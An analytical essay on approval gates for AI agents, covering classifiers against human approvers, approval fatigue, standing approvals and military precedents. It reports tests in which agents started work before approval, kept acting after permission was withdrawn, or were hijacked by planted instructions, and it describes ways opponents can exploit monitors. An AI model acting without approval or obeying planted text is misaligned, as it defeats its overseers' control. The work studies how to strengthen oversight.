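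The scores were no longer perfect on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control rules. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied 10 of the 767 permitted ones. Its wrong approval let a man view a whole folder because he owned one document inside it, much as an agent might treat approval for one invoice as covering the supplier's entire account. GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly denied 174 permitted requests. Requiring both models to approve a request removed the wrong approval but denied 171 more permitted requests than Qwen alone. On this mix of requests, the second reviewer is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than 171 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Wrongly approving a contract termination might meet that test, but wrongly approving a small refund wouldn't.

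These cases were fictional and drafted with AI assistance, and each involved a single decision. The guardrails also received the policy and the evidence of permission directly. Auto mode's classifier has to find the permission in a long conversation, with much of the context missing, which may be why Ji and colleagues found so many misses. Current models seem able to compare an action with a clear grant, which is another reason to store approvals as records.

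The manager could test her gate the same way, by submitting one payment stop four times: with her own approval, with approval from a deputy who holds her authority, with an approval she has since withdrawn, and with an approval for a different invoice. The gate should allow the stop in the first two cases and hold it in the others.

### Tying an approval to what the approver saw

Confirming who gave an approval doesn't establish what they approved. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee passing a face scan and approving an agent's order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that raises the quantity and changes the delivery address. The scan still proves who she is, but she never agreed to the new order. Tsipursky argues that any material change should cancel the approval and require a new decision,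 and that even an unchanged approval should expire, perhaps after five minutes.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe software that could enforce this. When a person approves an action, the system freezes a copy of the evidence on the screen and stores it with the decision in a log that nobody can rewrite. A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the only password for the action. Before acting, it checks four things:

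1. The workflow actually passed through the required approval step.
2. The approval belongs to the version of the policy, and of the log, that the system fixed when the workflow began.
3. The item about to go out is identical to the approved one, including any edits the approver made.
4. If the system is reusing an earlier decision or applying an automatic rule, that decision or rule is valid for the present case.

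If any check fails, the adapter blocks the action. If the supplier later complains, the manager can use the frozen evidence to find out whether the agent showed her one stock record or two.

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 past decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance, but they haven't tested the design in a live system. The replay shows that such records are feasible, but not that they prevent harm. They also note that a valid record doesn't make the decision correct. The design fails if the agent has another way to act, for example because it can access the password.

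Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested one such check in *Reliable Before Profitable*. Their system, QuantHarness, uses AI agents to write trading strategies, and a model called the Judge must approve each strategy before the system freezes it as final. In 14 of 30 runs, the experimenters altered the strategy's code after the Judge had approved it. When the system compared the approved file with the one about to be frozen, it stopped all 14 altered versions and accepted the 16 unaltered ones. Without this check, it accepted all 14 altered versions under the old approval.

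The experimenters made the changes themselves, so the test doesn't show how often agents alter something after approval. The changes were also only code comments, which had no effect on how the strategy traded. The check was right to stop them, because software can't easily tell a harmless change from a harmful one, but in ordinary use each such stop would be a false alarm.

A separate QuantHarness test showed that agents may not wait for approval. The agent could either wait one scheduling cycle or start building a dataset while approval was pending. It started early in 22 of 30 runs. A gate blocked all 22 attempts, and without the gate all 22 created files.

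To limit unnecessary repeat requests, the manager could decide in advance which details require new approval if they change. For a withheld payment, these might be the supplier, the invoice, the amount and the latest stock record. Correcting a typing error in an internal note then wouldn't send the request back to her. For a letter to the supplier, any change to the text should require new approval, since a few added words can turn a reminder into a threat. The agent shouldn't decide which changes are material, because it would then be judging the scope of its own approval.

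An approval should also work only once. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) treats it as a single-use right that lists the target, the permitted changes and what must stay the same. If a network fault makes the agent retry, the software detects that the approval has already been used and doesn't withhold a second payment.

Checking that the item is unchanged isn't enough if the manager has changed her mind. In tests by Santos-Grueiro, agents fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the result after the owner had withdrawn permission. A service that checked only whether the published resource had changed accepted all 12 releases. A service that also checked the permission at the moment of publishing accepted none, and in 11 of the 12 cases the agent then published to a test site it had separate permission to use. The agents couldn't be relied on to notice a withdrawal themselves. In related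 tasks, agents running on five models knew the rule but mostly carried on unless they were told of the change, even when they could have looked it up.

The software also has to check that a single approval meets all the conditions. Suppose the manager approves a hold on an invoice. The supplier then issues a corrected invoice, and she approves a hold on that one but later withdraws the second approval. If the software checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval matches the current invoice, both checks will pass, even though her only live approval is for the old invoice.

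### Approval down a chain of agents

In large tasks, an orchestrating agent often hands parts of the work to subagents. The purchasing agent, for example, might tell a payments subagent to "hold invoice 118 until the parts arrive". The subagent receives that instruction where a user's message would normally be, so a classifier that watches only the subagent will treat it as the user's own request, even if the purchasing agent made it up.

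Anthropic deals with this by running a classifier at both ends of the handover. When the orchestrator delegates a task, the classifier still has access to what the user asked for and can block the handover. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case instructions planted in a web page or file have hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem at this stage, it attaches a warning to the results but doesn't discard them.

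Vague handovers between agents will probably remain a weak point. A purchasing agent may see no harm in telling a subagent to "resolve the dispute with the supplier", but the subagent may read this as permission to withhold a payment. It would be safer for the purchasing agent to pass on the number of the approval record, and for the accounting system to look up what the manager approved. The subagent would then have no more authority than the manager gave, however the agents above it phrased the task.

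A lookup at the last moment also helps when the manager withdraws her approval. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a withdrawal may not reach every agent in a chain, so one further down continues as if consent were still in force. Without a clear scope, consent can also spread indefinitely to parties the user never meant to involve. The manager might approve "chasing the debt" and find that her agent has passed the job to a collection firm, whose own agent threatens to sue. Withdrawing approval at that point can stop a lawsuit, but the collection firm already has the records and the supplier has read the threat.

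### Standing approvals

A standing approval, such as an "always allow" rule, lets a principal approve a whole kind of action in advance. Users need such approvals because, as Wang and colleagues observe, one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file change and command. But a standing approval also widens what the agent may do, often by more than the user realises, because she grants it while looking at one harmless example and it then applies to cases she has never seen. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that such grants accumulate, with no systematic way to narrow them.

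Standing approvals also fit the five conditions badly. The manager has the authority, but she names a kind of action rather than a target, and she can't know the facts of future cases. This hardly matters for reminders, because the facts would seldom change her answer, but whether to withhold a payment depends above all on the facts.

Suppose each question costs $20 of the manager's time and a wrongful payment stop leads to a $50,000 dispute. A standing approval then saves money only if she would have refused fewer than one request in 2,500, so she would have to be almost certain that she would approve any payment stop the agent might propose.

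The replayed decisions in *Guarded Commits* suggest that people are less consistent than that. When the system reused earlier decisions on writing suggestions, it could skip 72% of the reviews, but the person had decided differently in about 38% of the skipped cases. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the system matched the text before each suggestion, not the suggestion itself. It is easy to make the same mistake with a standing approval by matching the supplier and the amount but not the reason for the deduction. In code review, where the match had to include the proposed change and the test results, the system could skip only 0.9% of the reviews.

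The permissive measures in military rules are also standing approvals. The rule that let British troops in Afghanistan shoot people laying mines saved patrols time they couldn't spare, but it also greatly increased the number of soldiers who could act on their own judgment about whether a man with a shovel was laying a mine.

Armies manage such grants more carefully than most software does. A commander issues each measure for a particular operation and can withdraw it, and American messages carry a serial number and a reason. People usually create an "always allow" rule to get rid of a prompt. The manager could copy the military form by giving each standing approval a number, a reason, a limit and an end date, and keeping them all on one page where she can cancel them.

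Santos-Grueiro accepts an "always allow" rule as valid if, for each action, the software can use the rule's recorded scope to derive an approval that covers every detail. "Always allow payment holds" is too loose for that. "Until 31 December, hold back up to $500 per invoice from this supplier for goods that a clerk has recorded as damaged" is much better, because the accounting system can check every part of it.

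## Whether the person approving really decides

The accounting system can check that the purchasing manager approved a payment stop, for which invoice and how recently, but not whether she read the request. If she approves everything, the agent's wrong guesses go through much as they would without a gate, and the records will show that she chose each dispute herself.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

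In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The table compares the testers' answers with the decisions of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

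| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers would also have been a poor backup for the classifier, since they caught only six of the 116 commands it let through.

Part of the problem is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to them. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But fatigue during the session can't explain why fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other software, failed to understand the command, or cared little about a computer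 that wasn't theirs. A company that only reduced the number of prompts might raise the refusal rate only to about 17%, which is still far too low for a gate on hostile steps.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers had no project or data of their own to lose, so a manager whose own supplier is at stake would probably take more care. Every prompt concerned a coding command. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for this study, and an approver who refused everything would have scored 100%. The classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate in earlier tests suggests it wasn't refusing everything. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He also wanted more independent verification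 of Anthropic's security claims.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who work on fragile live systems may be more likely to keep manual approval. That would raise the rate for manual approval even if they reviewed every command carefully.

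### Approving out of habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article, compared with 93% in its March account. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect approver would allow 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. It is more worrying because people also approved most of the planted commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

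Some approval prompts give even a careful person little information on which to base a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, as a prompt for "make clean" would.

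Software professionals interviewed for a 2026 study said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Let the Agent Do It?*, which reports the interviews, warns against software treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. This is a problem for any agent that uses a manager's past answers to learn when to stop asking. If she approved fifty deductions because she was busy, the agent will wrongly infer that she wants deductions made.

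Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to stop people from approving actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and can't show cause, but they don't support the idea that a few cautionary tales would make the purchasing manager vigilant.

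### Do larger decisions get more attention?

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that asking people about fewer, larger decisions could help. It might work for the reason Wang and colleagues give for resolving ambiguities before the agent starts: the user is still thinking about the task then, and later questions interrupt other work.

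People do spend effort on large pieces of an agent's output. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that with AI tools, reviewers wrote 35% more comments on each proposed set of code changes. The average review also lengthened from about seven days to ten and a half, although some of that may be waiting time.

But the 39% measures disagreement, which has causes other than attention to danger. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands. Rejecting a plan is also easy and useful, because the user can say what to change before the agent starts work, whereas refusing a command halfway through a task holds everything up. A user who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong database has paid attention, but might still overlook a step that deletes the backups.

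The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues mostly stepped in for reasons of the first kind. 65% had done so because the agent misunderstood the task, and 54% because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated. Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%).

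People probably pay more attention to larger decisions, but nobody has shown that this helps them catch dangerous steps. Researchers could test this directly by planting a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic planted commands in prompts. Approval of a plan covers only the steps it names, so the purchasing agent should ask the manager once, in a request that sets out the missing delivery, both warehouses' records and each proposed step with its amount.

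### What a fallible approver is worth

The earlier calculation assumed an approver who never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she catches a share d of the actions she wouldn't want and approves the rest. Asking is then worth

pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c.

With the same numbers as before (a 97% chance that the guess is right, a $1,000 gain, a $200,000 loss and a $20 cost of asking), this comes to 950 − 6,000(1 − d) dollars. The table's middle values of d come from the study of coding commands and are only illustrative, since how often managers catch unwanted contract terminations is unknown.

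| Approver | Share of unwanted actions caught | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | −$4,750 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | −$4,234 |
| Break-even | about 84% | $0 |
| Classifier | 89% | $290 |
| Perfect approver | 100% | $950 |

Acting without asking is worth −$5,030, so even the tired tester is better than no gate. A question that costs $20 is worth asking if the approver catches more than one in 300 unwanted terminations. But refraining is worth $0, so if the approver catches less than 84% of unwanted terminations, the manager would do better to forbid the agent to end contracts and end them herself when she wants to.

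The approver has to catch a larger share of wrongful terminations when each one costs more. If a wrongful termination cost $20,000, asking the average tester would be worth $432. If it cost $1 million, the approver would have to catch about 97% of them, which is more than the classifier caught. The manager required approval for hostile steps because a wrong one could be ruinous, so a half-attentive approver does the least good on those steps.

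Better approval screens can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about agents handling email, documents and purchasing. Each saw one of four kinds of screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
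| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance.

The best screen raises the value of asking from −$2,431 to −$637 on the manager's figures, counting the benefit lost when she refuses a termination she would have wanted. That is a large gain, but asking is still worse than refraining. The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than she would, because half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, while only 3% of the purchasing agent's would be unwanted. According to the study, habituation is likely to become the main risk when violations are rare.

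### When the approver trusts the agent's account

An approver can read a whole request and still just adopt the agent's view of the matter. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and to look less hard for evidence against it. This is a different problem from fatigue, which leads approvers not to read the request at all.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured this influence in a randomised trial. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, estimating whether an advisory programme for farms had worked and recommending whether to expand or end it. The job involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change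 its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without its influence, they would have chosen it 50% of the time. When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Asking the purchasing manager whether she made up her own mind would therefore reveal very little about whether she did.

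Having a view beforehand gave analysts some protection from the agent's influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expansion to all farms, 54% of analysts supported the expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers say this is because the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on a threshold set for the programme.

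Both options in the trial were always reasonable, so it measured how much the agent influenced the analysts, not how often they made mistakes. An analyst with no strong view loses little by following a competent assistant. The agent was also trying to persuade, which an ordinary purchasing agent might not do. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Even with these limitations, the 86% rate doesn't look like chance, but the trial doesn't show how often the analysts would have accepted a harmful proposal.

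In the late-delivery case, the agent believes that the supplier has defaulted. Its request might read "Supplier three days late, no reply to reminder, recommend withholding $4,000". Even if every word is accurate, the manager would be deciding how to respond to a default when the question that matters is where the parts are. The superior who allowed the Vincennes to fire was in the same position, since he knew only what the ship's crew had told him.

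She can protect herself by setting her criterion before any dispute arises, much as the threshold seems to have anchored the analysts' recommendation. If she has decided to withhold payment only after both warehouses confirm in writing that nothing arrived, the agent's description of the supplier matters much less. The software can also present requests without nudging her. The permission prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describe each action without recommending approval, and the purchasing agent's request could likewise leave out "recommend".

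### A classifier in the person's place

If people approve most of what they see, a company might reasonably let a classifier decide instead. The classifier caught far more of the planted commands than people did, doesn't tire, and responds immediately. The case for using one is strong for a coding agent that proposes hundreds of commands a day, because the realistic alternative is a person who clicks through the prompts or has switched them off.

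Wang and colleagues argue that people should keep approving agents' actions. Some decisions depend on facts that only the user has, and no model can supply them, however capable it becomes. The same planted instructions may also mislead both an agent and the model guarding it. Their third argument is that products had converged on human approval. Of the 21 agent products they reviewed as of April 2026, 15 used it while the agent was running, and by their count none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That argument is weaker now, because auto mode, which was already in preview at the time, makes this check and is now the default on several plans.

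The evidence so far on planted instructions favours the newer models, but it is little help in judging the classifier. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack three Claude models running in auto mode, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with no safeguards, so nearly all the resistance came from the agents themselves.

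The argument from missing facts is much stronger. The commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, so the classifier could recognise that from the text. But ending a contract looks the same whether or not the manager wants it ended. In the test by Ji and colleagues, where the danger depended on which item the agent acted on, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised changes it checked. At that miss rate, asking the classifier about contract terminations would be worth −$3,268. A manager who knows the supplier might do better or worse than that, and we can't determine which from Anthropic's 13.6%.

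A classifier is a second model that infers from the conversation what the principal would probably allow, so its approval is not explicit approval from the principal, even when the inference is correct. If it lets the purchasing agent end a contract and the supplier retaliates, the firms are in a dispute that nobody at either one chose, which is what the gate was meant to prevent.

As a defender of classifiers could point out, a manager who approves a request without reading it has hardly chosen the dispute either. A company therefore can't satisfy the gate's purpose just by putting a person's name on the record. But it can make unread approvals less common by sending her fewer requests, giving her better evidence and setting a fixed criterion. A more accurate classifier would still lack the authority to commit the company.

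### Dividing the decisions

A classifier needs no authority to refuse an action, because a refusal commits the firm to nothing. This suggests dividing decisions by type of action. The classifier can decide alone on the many technical steps inside the company's own systems, where danger tends to be visible in the command or its effects. It may also refuse hostile or coercive steps against another party, and steps that risk irreparable loss, but only the manager may approve them.

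*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes a related division of work between a monitor and a person. The monitor tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's stated limits. Without human help, it cut harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, while each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks. The monitor sometimes lacked the evidence to judge, and the paper suggests sending those cases to a person and stating what is missing. For the purchasing manager, a request marked "no record from the second warehouse" would be more useful than one marked "risk: medium".

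Combining a person with a good automated judge doesn't guarantee better decisions. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists received predictions from an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. On average, they did no better with it, apparently because they didn't know when to defer to it and when to rely on themselves. If the classifier and the manager must both approve a request, she doesn't have to decide when to defer to the classifier. She probably shouldn't see that it has passed a request, since she might then stop checking.

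Filtering also makes her task harder. If 3% of the agent's proposed terminations are unwanted and the classifier removes 89% of those, only about one in 300 of the requests that reach her will be unwanted. After approving 200 good requests in a row, she will find it hard to read the next one as though it might start a dispute. She may never see that many contract terminations, which is one reason to keep the class of actions that need her approval small.

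On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check would replace the user's approval in much non-coding work. The safety data in the August article cover only Claude Code, so they can't show how well the check recognises an email that a supplier would read as a threat. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That is sensible advice, but Anthropic's own study shows that such a review may achieve little if it is just one more prompt in a long series.

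The manager can measure her own attention the way Anthropic measured its testers'. A colleague could occasionally slip in a false request that the software is set never to carry out, such as a payment stop for goods that the attached record shows as delivered. She would have to refuse 18 such requests in a row to be 95% confident that she catches more than the 84% needed in the example. There may be fewer real payment stops than that in a year, so she would probably use fewer false ones and accept less certainty. She could learn from even three or four whether she is reading the requests, and knowing that some are false would give her a reason to keep reading.

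## Delay, silence and opponents who exploit the gate

A manager who reads every request carefully may still answer too late. Suppose the purchasing agent asks on Friday evening whether it may withhold a payment, and she has switched off her phone until Monday. The agent can't infer what she wants from her silence, so the gate needs a rule for what happens until she replies.

### When no answer comes

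The agent can leave the gated action undone, go ahead with it, or take a lesser step that needs no approval, such as buying a few days' supply of parts elsewhere. If it goes ahead, the gate has only delayed the action.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent can carry on and try a safer way. Anthropic chose this design so that the agent only has to retry after a wrong refusal. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 harmless actions has about an 87% chance of at least one wrong refusal, so ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical. The agent is stopped only after repeated refusals, and if it is running unattended, the software then ends the process.

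Ending the process suits a coding task, because the files stay where they are and the developer can resume in the morning. A purchasing agent that shut down on Friday evening would stop paying invoices and answering suppliers, who might take the silence for a hostile act. Such an agent should hold only the gated action and continue with payments and ordinary correspondence.

Nuclear forces face an extreme version of this problem. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver calls it the always/never dilemma, because leaders want weapons that always work when they give the order and never go off when they don't. A lock that opens only with the president's code helps prevent unauthorized use. But if an enemy can kill the president before he sends the code, the locked weapons are useless, and an enemy who knows this has a reason to strike him first. Letting commanders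 fire on their own authority reduces this risk, but gives more people the chance to start a nuclear war by mistake.

The United States has used both methods. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him. A few years later, the Kennedy administration began fitting coded locks to American nuclear weapons in Europe. Britain decides in advance how its missile submarines should respond to silence. Each prime minister writes a sealed letter to the submarines' commanders, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. The contents are secret, so an enemy can't count on silence leading to inaction.

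The purchasing manager can also decide beforehand what her silence means by comparing the harm of waiting with the harm of a wrong step. Ending a contract can usually wait until Monday, so silence should mean no. But if the contract requires complaints within seven days, the firm could lose its rights by waiting. She could let the agent send a notice on the sixth day if she hasn't replied, saying that the firm has no record of the delivery and reserves its position, but making no demand or threat.

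### Beirut, 1983

On 23 October 1983, a truck bomb at Beirut airport destroyed the headquarters of a US Marine battalion serving in a multinational peacekeeping force, killing 241 American military personnel. The sentries' rifles were unloaded, and a rule required an officer's permission to get a weapon ready. The official inquiry set up by the US Defense Secretary, DOD Commission (1983), gives a more complicated account than one that simply blames this rule.

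The Marines at the airport carried a card with rules of engagement that required them to keep a loaded magazine in the rifle, but not to chamber a round unless an officer ordered it or they had to act in immediate self-defence. That exception covered an attack like this one. The rifles were empty because the Marine commander had issued a stricter local order forbidding magazines in rifles at posts inside the compound. He feared that an accidental shot might hurt a civilian. Every Marine the inquiry interviewed had worried about that restriction.

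The truck broke through the wire at more than 35 miles an hour. At that speed, it would cover the 330 feet from the nearby road to the building in less than seven seconds. One sentry suspected a bomb at once, but by the time he had inserted a magazine, chambered a round and taken aim, the truck was inside the building.

A loaded rifle would have saved him a few seconds, though it might not have stopped the truck. The DOD Commission also judged that the bomb, equivalent to over 12,000 pounds of TNT, would probably have caused major damage and many casualties even if it had exploded on the road. The inquiry blamed the battalion commander for having about 350 people work or sleep in and around that one building. A congressional subcommittee also criticised physical security. According to Time's *The Marines draw heavy fire for laxity in the Beirut bombing*, the subcommittee found that the truck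 had driven through an iron gate left open.

The approval rule therefore explains little of the loss. Confusion over authority seems to have mattered more. After a bomb destroyed the US embassy in Beirut that April, the Marines guarding the embassy's new premises received a different card, which classed an attempt to break through a barrier as a hostile act. The commander at the airport thought this applied only to the embassy guards. His superiors in Europe thought he had always had the authority to stop such vehicles by force. When his side asked for that authority after the bombing, headquarters replied that the existing rules already gave it.

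The sentries therefore lacked a permission that headquarters believed they had held for more than a year. A company could make the same mistake if a manager thinks her agent may pause a suspicious account but the software makes it wait for her approval. She could check for this by running a test alert at a quiet time.

### Srebrenica, 1995

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the United Nations had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. A lightly armed Dutch battalion in the UN force there could request NATO air support. Under an arrangement known as the dual key, both the UN and NATO had to consent before the aircraft attacked. A request first had to go up the UN chain of command, from the battalion through Tuzla and Sarajevo to Zagreb, where the force commander, General Bernard Janvier, and the civilian head of the mission,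 Yasushi Akashi, both had to approve it.

The UN Secretary-General's report *The Fall of Srebrenica* (1999) traces the requests for air support. The attack began on 6 July, and UN staff in Sarajevo discouraged the early requests because they thought the situation didn't yet meet the conditions. On the evening of 10 July, Janvier considered another request and decided to wait until morning. At dawn, the Dutch expected air strikes while headquarters expected a new request. NATO aircraft that had been in the air since early morning flew back to Italy to refuel. Janvier and Akashi gave their approval around midday, and the first bombs fell at about 2:40 p.m., when Serb soldiers were already in the town. The Serbs then threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had captured, and the air attacks stopped.

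The UN's long approval chain and the misunderstanding at dawn delayed the aircraft by hours. The need for NATO's consent added no delay, because NATO was willing to act, but the people at the top of the UN chain were reluctant to agree. The Bosnian Serbs had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage after NATO air strikes in May. UN leaders feared for their troops, and also that they would be unable to control how far air power went once they authorised it. The Secretary-General's report nevertheless concludes that the attacks on Dutch posts had clearly justified air support days before the town fell.

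With a shorter procedure, the same reluctant people would have faced the same question sooner. Aircraft might then have been over the town on the morning of 11 July, but nobody can know whether that would have saved it. The case is still a serious argument against gates, because restraint can be as deadly as escalation. A principal who reserves a decision therefore has to be ready to approve the action as well as refuse it.

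The attackers also expanded their aims when they met little response. According to the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal's 2001 judgment against General Radislav Krstić, they originally planned to shrink the enclave. On 9 July, encouraged by weak resistance and the lack of any significant international reaction, the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić authorised them to take the town.

### What an opponent can do with the knowledge

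An opponent who knows how a gate works can act before approval comes. If a supplier knows that the purchasing manager never answers at weekends, its agent can sell her reserved production slot to someone else on Friday evening, and the other customer's parts will be on the machines by Monday.

Any fixed limit on a response can help an opponent in this way. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the initial plan for a 1981 American naval exercise off Libya restricted US forces more than the law required. They would not fire until someone fired on them, and would end any pursuit once the attackers left the exercise area. A Libyan pilot who knew the plan could have fired first and then escaped pursuit by leaving the area.

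Opponents can also take steps too small to trigger an approval request. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrates this with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades. No single step seems worth a fight to his parents, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Suppose the manager wants to hear only about deliveries that are more than 2% short. A supplier could send 98.5% of every order and bill for all of it. On orders of $2 million a month, the supplier would overcharge by $30,000 a month, and the agent would never ask her about it. The agent could keep a running total of how much each supplier has overcharged, much as it can total its own steps against a supplier, and ask her once the total is large enough.

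Random checks would help too. If the agent sends her one in twenty small shortfalls, a supplier that gains $75 from each has no reason to continue if she can impose a penalty above $1,500. The checks work even if the supplier knows about them, as long as it can't predict which deliveries she will examine.

Opponents can also target the approver. They might wait until she is on holiday, bury her in trivial disputes, or make approval painful, as the Bosnian Serbs did by taking hostages. They might also exploit software that stops an agent after repeated refusals. By planting instructions in a document, they might provoke three refused commands in a row and shut down an unattended agent when it suits them.

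### How quickly approval has to come

A simple model shows how fast an approver must be to deter such behaviour. Suppose a supplier gains $10,000 from each encroachment, such as selling a reserved slot. The purchasing agent can reply at once with a mild measure that costs the supplier $4,000. With the manager's approval, it can add a penalty that costs the supplier $20,000, but this arrives in time only with probability q. The supplier's expected profit is

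$10,000 − $4,000 − $20,000 × q.

This is negative when q is above 0.3, so the manager doesn't have to be constantly available. A supplier that expects her to respond in time in two cases out of five will leave the slot alone, provided it also believes she will say yes.

She could remove the gate and let the agent impose the penalty itself, which would deter the supplier even more. But the agent sometimes detects an encroachment that never happened. Suppose this happens in 2% of weeks, and each time, punishing the innocent supplier starts a conflict that costs the manufacturer $500,000. Ungated retaliation then costs $10,000 a week on average.

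The table compares three arrangements. It assumes that the manufacturer loses as much as the supplier gains from each real encroachment, that a deserved penalty does not start a wider conflict, and that the manager catches 90% of the agent's mistakes.

| Arrangement | Does the supplier encroach? | Manufacturer's average weekly loss |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | No | $10,000, from mistaken penalties |
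| Gate, with approval in time 20% of the time | Every week | $10,000, from encroachments |
| Gate, with approval in time 50% of the time | No | At most $1,000, from mistaken penalties |

With these numbers, a gate that is too slow is no better than no gate, while a moderately fast one saves nearly everything. The ranking depends on the cost of a mistaken penalty. If a mistaken penalty started a dispute costing only $50,000, ungated retaliation would lose $1,000 a week, and the manager might reasonably let the agent act alone. The saving also depends on the manager's attention. If she caught mistakes only as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the loss in the last row could reach $8,640.

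The model applies only to an opponent that calculates its gains. In the late-delivery case, the supplier had delivered on time, so there was nothing to deter, and a faster penalty would only have started the dispute sooner.

### Is a gated threat believable?

People often doubt a threat because carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. A supplier may expect the manager to calm down and decide she would rather keep a good supplier than punish it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling observes that handing the decision to someone else can remove this doubt. His examples include thugs whom extortionists hire to collect money, and a military commander known to be ready to fight. An agent that retaliates without asking would serve the same purpose, because the supplier couldn't hope for the manager to reconsider.

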